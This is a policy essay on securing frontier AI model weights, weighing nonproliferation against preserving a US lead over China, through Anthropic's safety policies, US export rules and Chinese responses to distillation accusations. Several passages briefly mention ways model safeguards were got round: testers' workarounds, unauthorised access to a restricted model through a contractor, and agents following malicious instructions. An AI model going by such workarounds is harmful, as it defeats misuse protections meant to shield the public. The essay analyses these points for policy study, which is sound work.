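Anthropic turned the nonproliferation argument into a rule for its own staff. It says its safety policy was originally meant to be a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help create dangerous weapons, for example, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. In May 2025 it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule that out.

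Anthropic says the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers include politically motivated hackers, organised cybercriminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack widely without singling the company out. The standard excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, along with about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state.

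Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The concern was that the model could give people with basic scientific training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A government with its own weapons scientists would gain little from such help. This reasoning would not work for someone who wanted to preserve a national lead, because a rival state would gain a great deal from the model in other fields.

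A sceptic could reply that the exclusion was also convenient, and both explanations could be true. Outside assessments suggest that Anthropic could not then have kept out a determined state, and so could not have met a standard that covered such states.

Leaving out certain insiders is harder to justify. In the same month, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders, where the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The company counts any insider as sophisticated who has standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This would include an engineer who decides on principle that the weights belong to the public, one of the people Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop. Anthropic does not promise that the standard will stop him, though some of the new controls would make it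 harder for him to take the weights. Anyone who wants access to them needs a colleague's approval, and early limits on outgoing data should eventually make it hard to move such large files unnoticed.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The parts on theft look like this:

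| What a model could do | Whose theft would matter | What the industry should do | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Take precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them |
| Help to make new chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past disasters | Well-resourced teams | Reach roughly RAND's SL4 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise governments |
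| Automate top-level research in fields such as weapons or AI | Anyone, including teams that top-tier states back | Reach roughly SL4, depending on the strongest likely attacker | Carry out ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers |

The company says it can't be the only one to follow the industry recommendations, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development. Its own plans therefore fall short of the recommendations in the lower two rows of the table. Its promises are least definite in the row that includes the threat from states.

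That row also mentions the "global balance of power", which sounds like lead preservation, but Anthropic adds a condition that suggests the aim is to prevent proliferation. Developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to regard one another as threats to their weights. In principle, this could include a Chinese laboratory that kept the same strict rules. Someone defending an American lead would object to a well-run Chinese laboratory having the same model, perhaps more than to a badly run one having it. Until such a regime exists, the condition has little practical effect, and Chinese intelligence remains one of the strongest attackers.

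Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, largely keeps the February version's wording on theft, but Anthropic revised the threshold in the middle row in May 2026. The test is now whether a model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists for a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. Such a team is a more believable weight thief than a lone amateur because it could afford to hire hackers.

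### Mythos Preview

The argument became more pressing in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of what it could do in computer attacks. Companies sell access to most of their models to nearly anyone, so a criminal can simply open an account. When a company withholds a model, he has to steal the weights or get in through somebody who has permission. Unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's access, which securing the weights would not have prevented.

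*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites the model as a reason for the American and Chinese governments to discuss keeping AI from helping "bad actors" with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander repeat an argument by the scholars Yang and Zhang that a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese industry would hurt the world as the COVID pandemic did. If that is right, Americans have a selfish reason to want China's factories well defended. The article also reports that the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before release.

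This is an opinion piece, so it shows how the argument is made, not what either government believes. Stopping proliferation is also harder to separate from gaining a national advantage than it looks from Washington. Withholding a model from the public keeps it from criminals, but also from Chinese banks and power companies, which have to defend themselves against the same kinds of attack. If American companies can use the model to find and repair their weaknesses first, a policy aimed at criminals will also give the United States an advantage.

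### Would terrorists steal the weights?

Most terrorist groups would have easier ways to get help from AI than stealing the weights of a leading model. They could pay for a public service and try to get around its restrictions with prompts, or they could download an open-weight model, which would make theft unnecessary if it met their needs. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a recent evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

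Theft becomes more attractive as public services get better at stopping misuse. Biosecurity experts consulted by Anthropic thought the main danger was that a model could help someone through long processes that often fail, which would mean consulting it repeatedly. On a public service, that person would need a way around the safeguards that kept working while the company watched for it. Anthropic's testers found a few potentially effective workarounds, for which the company says it has identified remedies. Someone with their own copy of the weights would need no workaround, and nobody would be monitoring them. So weight security matters most when a closed model is well guarded against misuse and clearly better than anything people can download, which may be true for only some months after its release.

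Terrorists would not have to steal the weights themselves. A criminal gang might steal and sell them, or an activist might publish them. A state's stolen copy could also leak. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that came from the American National Security Agency. Within weeks the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. A Chinese agency could likewise lose a stolen model, even if its government firmly opposed terrorism. This risk is a reason to keep states from stealing weights, apart from any concern for a national lead. It also counts against the position of Hendrycks and colleagues, who would leave weights exposed to the most capable states.

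How much a stolen model would help is less certain, especially in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues cite tests in which some leading models without safeguards scored above experts on virology questions. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4 clearly better than an earlier model at tasks connected with acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. But the company could not say whether the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training. These tests measure knowledge and planning, not whether a beginner could keep a cell culture alive, notice contamination or produce a dangerous quantity of anything. The results justify precautions, given how bad the worst outcome is, but they don't establish that a novice with a stolen model could build a biological weapon.

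The case is stronger for computer attacks, because a model can do much of the work itself and no laboratory is needed. Criminal hackers know how to use what the model produces, make money from it, and are among the few non-state groups that might have the skill to steal the weights. Organised crime is therefore a more convincing example of a potential thief than a terrorist cell, although politicians may find it easier to agree about the threat from terrorists.

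### Two meanings of "proliferation"

In nuclear policy, "proliferation" has mainly meant the spread of weapons to more states. The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear powers to hand their weapons to anyone, but its core is a promise by states without such weapons not to acquire them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a treaty that united the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, which makes it sound closer to their own proposal than it is.

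Their terms shift in a similar way. They define "rogue actors" as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", and North Korea, whose cyber thefts they describe elsewhere, would be an obvious candidate. North Korea is also China's neighbour and treaty ally, so Beijing may not regard a policy against pariah states as neutral. Anthropic has also included states in its rules, adding a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

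Sometimes the state in question is China. To illustrate smuggling, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a firm in Singapore that buys AI chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China. The example is part of a discussion of how to keep chips from rogue actors, although China is one of the powers whose help they want. They may have chosen it only because such smuggling is familiar, but a Chinese reader could still conclude that "nonproliferation" applies to China.

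We can tell which meaning an author has in mind by asking whether the author would object to a responsible, well-guarded Chinese laboratory having the same technology. Aschenbrenner would object, but Hendrycks and colleagues would apparently accept it for weights, since they want several responsible states to have powerful models. They are much closer to Aschenbrenner on chips. They criticise people who would sell advanced chips to adversaries, and they want to protect the West's "decisive AI chip advantage" over China.

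## Do the two purposes call for different security measures?

Few people who want American weights guarded say whether they would let a careful Chinese laboratory have the same technology, but the security measures they choose offer some evidence of their purpose. Most measures make sense for either purpose, since a company that fears spies and a company that fears criminals will both encrypt the files and limit who can open them. The purposes diverge on whether to treat people or companies differently because of their country and whether to help China guard its own weights.

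| Measure | To keep a lead over China | To stop proliferation | Which purpose explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against criminals and ordinary insiders | A state could buy what they steal | They are the thieves in question | Both |
| Defence against the best state services | China is the likely thief | A state's stolen copy could leak | Mostly the lead |
| Secrecy about general training methods | China has the chips to use them | Few groups could afford to use them | Mostly the lead |
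| Background checks on everyone with access | Finds foreign agents | Finds extremists and people with criminal ties | Both |
| Barring staff by nationality | Removes people whom Beijing could put under pressure | Citizenship reveals little about criminal intent | The lead |
| Export licences for weights, granted by country | Keeps weights from Chinese companies | Helps only where a country guards weights badly | Mostly the lead |
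| Publishing security methods | Reaches every American company, but also China | Reaches every laboratory | Both |
| Helping Chinese laboratories guard their weights | No reason to | Closes another source of leaks | Proliferation |
| Withholding American weights that have dangerous abilities | China can't download them | Terrorists can't download them | Both |
| Asking all countries to withhold such weights | Little reason, unless China's open models take American customers | Covers every source of a download | Mostly proliferation |

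### Spies, secrets and staff

Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for roughly RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and terrorists. Only fear of a top state intelligence service justifies the isolated networks of SL5. A company that builds to SL5 is therefore probably worried about a state, but it may not care about staying ahead of that state. The National Security Agency's hacking tools leaked in 2017, and a company that fears a similar leak could want SL5 purely to keep a copy stolen by China from reaching criminals.

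An observer can learn more about the purpose from which models get the strongest protection. Someone worried about proliferation would concentrate on models that can help with biological weapons or hacking. A model that is excellent at designing engines but no help to a terrorist would need SL5 only to protect a military or commercial lead.

Secrecy about algorithms suggests more clearly that the aim is to keep a national lead, because a country with big data centres can use better training methods at once, while a group that can't pay for a large training run has little use for them. But companies also keep methods secret from other American companies, so the motive may be profit. In the long run, secrecy might also help prevent proliferation. If the computing power needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of about 4,000 in eight years, and a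 run that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $25,000. Published methods would then put training within reach of small groups, though nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

Background checks serve both purposes, but they would cover different things. To find someone who might steal weights for a criminal gang, a company would look at debts, threats and extremist politics. To find someone who might steal them for China, it might also look at citizenship and at relatives whom the Chinese authorities could reach. Excluding all Chinese nationals makes sense only against China, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even then it could backfire. So the lack of such a ban is weak evidence that a government has given up on keeping its lead.

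Published security advice is ambiguous evidence of Washington's purpose. A government that wants hundreds of American companies to protect themselves has to circulate written advice, and Chinese engineers will read it whatever its purpose. Direct help to a Chinese laboratory would be much clearer evidence that Washington wants to prevent proliferation, because such help makes sense only as a way to stop leaks to terrorists and might deprive American intelligence of a source.

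### The 2024 memorandum

Under President Biden, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made it policy to protect American AI from foreign spies "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities" (Section 3.2). The same section addresses the risk of losing "critical technical artifacts", meaning things that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use, a description that fits weights. In that section, Biden also asked the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques or algorithmic improvements.

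Section 3.3 of the memorandum covers biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and its remedies differ from those for theft. Biden instructed the Commerce Department to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release, and the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy to develop classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks. He also wanted scientific publishers to help write voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models that could be misused. The measures against misuse are therefore mainly tests, while those against theft use counter-intelligence to keep a national lead.

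Parts of the text blur this division. It says American leadership lets "like-minded entities" reduce the risks of misuse together, so it treats the lead partly as a means of stopping proliferation. It also makes bringing in skilled foreigners, with "appropriate vetting", a national security priority, and it tells agencies to publish unclassified guidance on weaknesses in AI systems. Neither policy fits the closed, all-American project that a reader of Aschenbrenner's essays might expect.

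Section 3.2 refers only to "foreign states", but a Chinese official would easily understand that this includes China, and would also know from the text that a classified annex covers adversaries' use of AI. Still, the public text is unusually clear that the government wanted to protect American AI from spies to preserve the US lead.

### The export rule that never took hold

In Biden's last week in office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule requiring a licence to export some model weights. BIS announced the rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule also covered advanced chips. The control on weights exempted open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, according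 to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

Officials justified the rule on both grounds. The White House's fact sheet on it, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes restricting the transfer of closed weights to "non-trusted actors", which could mean anyone, and keeping "countries of concern" from advanced AI systems and the computing power to train them. Lawyers explaining the rule to clients emphasized different grounds. King & Spalding described an effort to stop countries of concern, including China, from obtaining chips and models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* described an effort to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors", and added that companies and countries willing to meet safety and security conditions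 would get access.

A nonproliferation rule would contain those conditions, since they depend on how well a customer guards the technology. Singling out countries of concern is harder to explain as nonproliferation, because a rule based on conduct alone would let a Chinese company with good security qualify.

The exemption for open-weight models could fit either purpose. It lets a terrorist download an open model without applying for an export licence, but officials trying to prevent proliferation may have thought that no open model was dangerous enough yet, or that they had no practical way to control publication. The exemption would also suit a government protecting a lead, provided that the best American models stayed closed.

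On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule and instructed officials not to enforce it, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reported. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 then formally removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

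The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from getting around existing chip controls by renting, and its announcement did not mention weights. The rule might still limit what a Chinese company could do with a stolen model, because running it widely takes many chips, but it would not stop a small group that needed only a few. Because the rule applies only to large-scale rental and depends on where a company has its headquarters, it suits a contest between states much better than a campaign against terrorists.

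BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this unusual attribution suggests that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. "Washington", like "Beijing", is shorthand for many government bodies, and one American rule may combine the purposes of several departments.

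As of December 2026, no general American export rule appears to cover model weights. Theft is still a crime, companies set their own security, and the government can intervene in particular cases, as it did in June.

### An order against foreigners

On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the company couldn't check every user's nationality as they used the models, so it switched them off for all customers. The department ended the order on 30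 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Lutnick's department had not publicly explained its reasons for the order. Anthropic, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, understood the department to be worried about a way around the safeguard that stopped people from using Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. If so, the concern was misuse, which falls under nonproliferation, but the order restricted access by nationality. As written, it did nothing to stop an American criminal from getting around the safeguard in the same way. It also shut out British and Canadian engineers, who pose no obvious threat to an American lead over China.

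Officials most likely used export-control law because it lets the government restrict foreigners quickly, and the United States has no comparable law for suspending a model that criminals might misuse. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported doubts about whether export-control law covers merely using a model. A nationality rule is normally good evidence that officials are concerned about a rival state, but it is weaker evidence when they had no other quick way to act.

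### Publishing American models

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall published weights. Anyone worried about terrorists should therefore want the most careful check to come before a developer publishes a dangerous model.

The Trump administration did the opposite in August 2026. Its framework for voluntary government review of advanced models before release covered closed models but exempted open-weight ones. Tech Brew suggests this may be because reviewing safeguards achieves little when anyone can remove them. That is true, but a review could also examine what the model can do without safeguards and advise against release. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework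 to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

People who want to preserve an American lead disagree about open models. Some would withhold American weights so that Chinese companies can't build on them. Others think publishing weights helps the United States. An article in Just Security argues that if American developers stopped publishing, China would not slow down, and governments, universities and small companies around the world would build on Chinese models instead. On this view, the lead consists partly of other people's dependence on American technology, so publishing weights protects the lead.

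To tell what a restriction on open models is for, one therefore has to see which models it covers. If it applies to all models above some level of dangerous ability, American and foreign alike, it is probably about proliferation. In the summer of 2026, some American officials suggested curbs on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. That grievance is commercial or national, and curbs in the United States would not keep a terrorist in another country from downloading the weights. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so American courts might also limit what any government can do about publication.

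### How much time does perfect security buy?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put open models about four months behind closed ones in May 2026. In July the British AI Security Institute estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. These figures allow a rough estimate of how long perfect weight security would delay different people.

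Suppose an American laboratory releases a closed model *a* months after finishing it, and an open model matches it *g* months after that release. Without security, China steals the weights as soon as they exist. With perfect security, it has to wait until a Chinese laboratory builds an equal model. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, so this happens *c* months before the open model is released, where *c* is how long the Chinese laboratory keeps its model to itself. Perfect security therefore delays China by *g* + *a* − *c* months.

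A group that waits to download the weights would not steal them itself, so security delays it only if somebody else would have stolen and published them. The table gives the delay in months for today's gap and for a gap of two years.

| What would happen without security | 4-month gap | 7-month gap | 24-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals the weights on release day | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| China steals them 3 months before release | 7 | 10 | 27 |
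| The same, but Chinese laboratories keep their own models for 2 months | 5 | 8 | 25 |
| A group waits, and a thief publishes the weights on release day | 4 | 7 | 24 |
| A group waits, and nobody leaks the weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits in one respect, because the table assumes that every theft succeeds and happens immediately. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that someone would steal the weights and publish them on release day, security would delay the waiting group by an average of 12 days with a four-month gap, or about ten weeks with a two-year gap. The table also assumes that the thief has enough chips to run the model.

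Other assumptions could make the figures too low. The three months before release are a guess, and companies may hold stronger models for longer or never release them. Theft might be the only way for an outsider to get unrestricted use of a restricted model such as Mythos Preview. An open model can also match a closed one on tests and still be worse at the task a thief wants it for.

The delay that security imposes on China also doesn't add up from one model to the next. If China could steal every new model on release day, it would always be level with what Americans had released, whereas with perfect security it would always be about four months behind.

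### A short lead

Strict security slows research as well as costing money. If American laboratories work at 90 per cent of full speed, which Aschenbrenner would accept, while China works at full speed and progresses without relying on American models, China gains a tenth of a month every month. A four-month lead would then last 40 months, and a two-year lead 20 years. The pause he wanted for safety would shrink the lead faster. Stopping for six months would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but would put a country with a four-month lead two months behind.

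This only weakens the case for guarding a lead. If the alternative is to lose the whole lead to theft at once, 40 months is worth accepting. Four months could also matter much more if AI systems came to do most AI research, because each month would then bring more progress. This second point depends on the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner predicts, so a reader who doubts it should value the security less.

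A better reply, which doesn't need such a prediction, is that the gap could change. China may be only four months behind partly because its companies distil American models and rent American chips. If the United States restricted both, the gap might grow, and guarding the weights would be worth more. Guarding them would then be part of a broader policy of denying China access to American AI. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead. Whether or not that is right, the broader the policy becomes, the harder it is to present guarding the weights as a measure against terrorists.

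### Downloads from China

American laboratories can't prevent proliferation alone. At least seven Chinese developers now produce powerful systems and release them with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington. The report cites an American government evaluation in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on American models.

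CNAS argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of the size of the American lead. This method would work for either purpose. It is the right way to think about proliferation because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous even if American models were two years ahead of it. But CNAS uses "proliferation" to mean the worldwide spread of Chinese systems, including other countries' dependence on them, and most of its report concerns rivalry with the Chinese state.

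A delay of a few months can still help defenders. Companies with early access to a new model can repair many weaknesses in their software before criminals can download an equally capable one, though power and water companies would need longer. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because in four months governments could only start to develop a vaccine and stockpile protective equipment.

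The gap for one dangerous skill may also be longer than the gap for general ability. A Chinese developer could remove data about viruses before training an open model, or publish most of its models and withhold the few dangerous ones. American weights that still had the skill would then be worth guarding against terrorists even after China had caught up in everything else. This depends on Chinese developers agreeing to hold something back, which American security measures can't make them do.

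## How has Beijing answered talk of an American lead?

Chinese officials describe American attempts to stay ahead in AI as hegemony and monopoly. They have mostly responded to talk of an American lead with statements of their own, and when they threaten to retaliate, it is usually over sanctions or trade restrictions. The closest case to weight security is a 2026 dispute over distillation, in which American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models without taking the weights.

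### The Manhattan Project proposals

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a race to AGI was easy to notice, since Reuters reported it the day it came out (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing a day later, reporters asked about Pakistan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Russia's nuclear doctrine, but the ministry's transcript shows no question about the Commission (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*). These briefings consist mainly of answers to questions, so the lack of a response there may only reflect what interested reporters that day. A brief search in Chinese found no official reply anywhere else, but this is weak evidence that there was none.

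An official reply to *Situational Awareness* would be more surprising, because governments seldom answer essays by private citizens. Chinese officials could have read it closely without any public sign of it.

Beijing did respond about chips. Nine days after the Commission's report, a reporter asked the Commerce Ministry about a rumour that Washington would restrict sales to as many as 200 Chinese chip companies. The rumour came from an email that the US Chamber of Commerce had reportedly sent to its members. The ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, said that China "firmly opposes overstretching the concept of national security" and the abuse of export controls, according to *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)*.

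The Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme to speed up science with AI, also did not come up at the Foreign Ministry's briefing two days after he signed the order creating it in November 2025. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2025*, is mostly about a quarrel with Japan. The order may have come up on another day.

Chinese scholars did comment on the mission. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai called it a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project. Trump's order itself compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, so the scholars were partly accepting his own description. That rhetoric may have shaped their reading as much as the order's more modest provisions did.

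Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, treats the mission as part of a longer American strategy in an essay collected by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI development, application and governance in China and the United States"). He writes that Washington began planning for AGI in 2016, under President Obama, and now uses export controls and spending on data centres to stay a technological generation ahead. But the 2016 report he cites as the start of this planning said that long-term worries about general AI should have little effect on current policy. Lu has apparently inferred an AGI strategy that didn't exist, and Commissioner Jacob Helberg may have made the same mistake about China when he told Reuters that it was racing towards AGI.

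Other Chinese scholars agree that American policy has become more about power. *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"; Cai and Wang, 2026) describes a shift in American AI strategy under Trump and cites earlier research that found the strategy more confrontational and less concerned with governance. *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) describes national security as central to Trump's policy, but still sees considerable room for cooperation on safety and technical standards.

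Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua University centre that published the 2026 essays, says the idea of "winning the AI race" has come to dominate American policy debate. She argues that treating China purely as a rival may help Americans agree among themselves, but that if people see every advance in AI as a win for one side, cooperation on safety will become politically impossible just when both countries need it.

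Qi Haotian of Peking University is gloomier. He thinks each country's armed forces feel pressure to match the other's new AI systems, so both could get the systems they want and still end up less secure. He also fears that AI will help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which is the advantage Aschenbrenner expects a lead to bring. Yet Qi denies that this is a security dilemma, because he thinks China and the United States each want to change things in their own favour, not just protect themselves. If he is right, Americans can't achieve much by explaining their motives better, because some of each side's suspicion is accurate.

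Since 2019, the Tsinghua centre has held unofficial talks on AI 14 times with the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and the essays draw on those talks. The writers have an interest in showing that such talks are worthwhile. A Chinese general or intelligence officer might care less about keeping cooperation possible.

### Rivalry and "AI hegemonism"

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused actors based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

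CGAIG, a centre on AI governance at Fudan University, responded in May. Its *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives two explanations for the campaign. The first is that American companies have spent billions of dollars on single training runs and want the government to protect their investment. The second is that officials want to promote the belief that Chinese progress rests on American work and that the United States has a lead nobody can replace. The centre concludes that Americans are using security concerns as a tool against competitors, and expects restrictions to push developers to innovate faster.

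CGAIG also accuses the Americans of double standards. Its most striking example is Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor's American developer that turned out to be based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, whereas Anthropic was complaining about people who used false accounts to access a closed one. Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained partly on outputs from OpenAI's models, are better examples, although neither competed commercially with OpenAI.

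On 5 June, China's state broadcaster asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about Western commentary that described AI as a contest between China and the United States. She replied that AI should not belong to the major countries, "still less dominated by contest and rivalry", according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026*. She was answering a friendly question about the press, so her reply stated China's general position more than it reacted to any American policy. Xi Jinping took the same line at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, saying that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026).

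The Commerce Ministry sounded much angrier ten days later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a powerful new model, Kimi K3, and American officials had said they would investigate Chinese developers for distillation and might impose sanctions. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the ministry called this "a typical form of AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests.

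The ministry argued that the accusation of distillation ignores the facts, because Chinese companies release their models so close in time to the leading American ones. This isn't very convincing, because a developer could distil an older American model and release the result a week after a newer one comes out. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The introduction to an American translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, points out that the ministry was denying the practice while describing it as widespread in both countries. The denial and the claim about American companies can both be true, but the claim about American companies would matter less if the denial were well supported.

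### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 America's National Security Agency, FBI, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about distillation. They accused Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. According to National Law Review, the companies they named included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

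The agencies said the distillation had been going on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", as AP reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). They alleged that the companies sent requests through several routes to get unauthorised access, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The advisory also recommended defences to American companies.

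The agencies were concerned largely because China is a rival. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, they warned that distillation was narrowing the gap between the two countries and could strengthen Chinese military and hacking abilities. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was blunter about wanting to keep the American lead. On the day of the advisory he said that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Global Times also quoted him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

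The Commerce Ministry replied the next day. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) prints the Chinese text beside an English translation. The spokesperson said that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, but spent more time defending distillation than denying it. He or she described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use and that helps poorer countries benefit from AI, and added that American companies distil Chinese models extensively and say so in their own research reports.

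The ministry's main charge was that Washington was using the fight against distillation as a pretext for industrial monopoly (以打击蒸馏为名，行产业垄断之实). It complained that by using its security agencies, Washington was tying the interests of certain companies to national security. It also accused Washington of pursuing technological hegemony and wanting a future in which "only the US can win". Like CGAIG in May, the ministry alleged greed as well as strategy.

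The spokesperson also repeatedly mentioned "computing power", although distillation means copying a model's outputs. This presumably referred to American chip controls. The ministry seems to regard the two disputes as one campaign, so it is hard to say how angry it would have been about the advisory alone.

The spokesperson ended by offering professional discussions through the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold, but said China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of cracking down on distillation". The ministry did not threaten countermeasures over the advisory itself. In July it had likewise reserved its "necessary measures" for actions that did real harm.

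The Foreign Ministry's reply that day was shorter and milder. Mao Ning asked the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China", called for more cooperation and made no threat, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*. The Commerce Ministry deals with trade restrictions and retaliation, so the difference may reflect a division of labour rather than a disagreement.

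Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that the rapid advance of Chinese models had made Washington anxious and that it was raising barriers to preserve its lead in frontier AI. The newspaper also objected that the advisory provided no evidence, though AP found it more detailed than earlier American accusations.

### From distillation to stolen weights

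The distillation dispute is only a loose analogy for weight security. Companies sell their models' outputs, so China can defend distillation as something everyone does, but it could hardly say the same of breaking into a company's servers and copying its files. If Washington accused China of stealing weights, Beijing would probably deny it and say much less about normal industry practice.

The advisory also accused companies by name, at a time when officials in Washington were already threatening sanctions. A laboratory can encrypt its weights and isolate its network without accusing anyone, so Beijing would probably object less strongly to such measures than the September reply suggests.

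The ministry complained about sanctions and about user agreements that shut out people in whole regions, but it did not single out the technical defences that the agencies had recommended. Beijing may mind exclusion by country more than it minds security. This is only a hint, because the ministry could have left an objection out of a public statement for many reasons.

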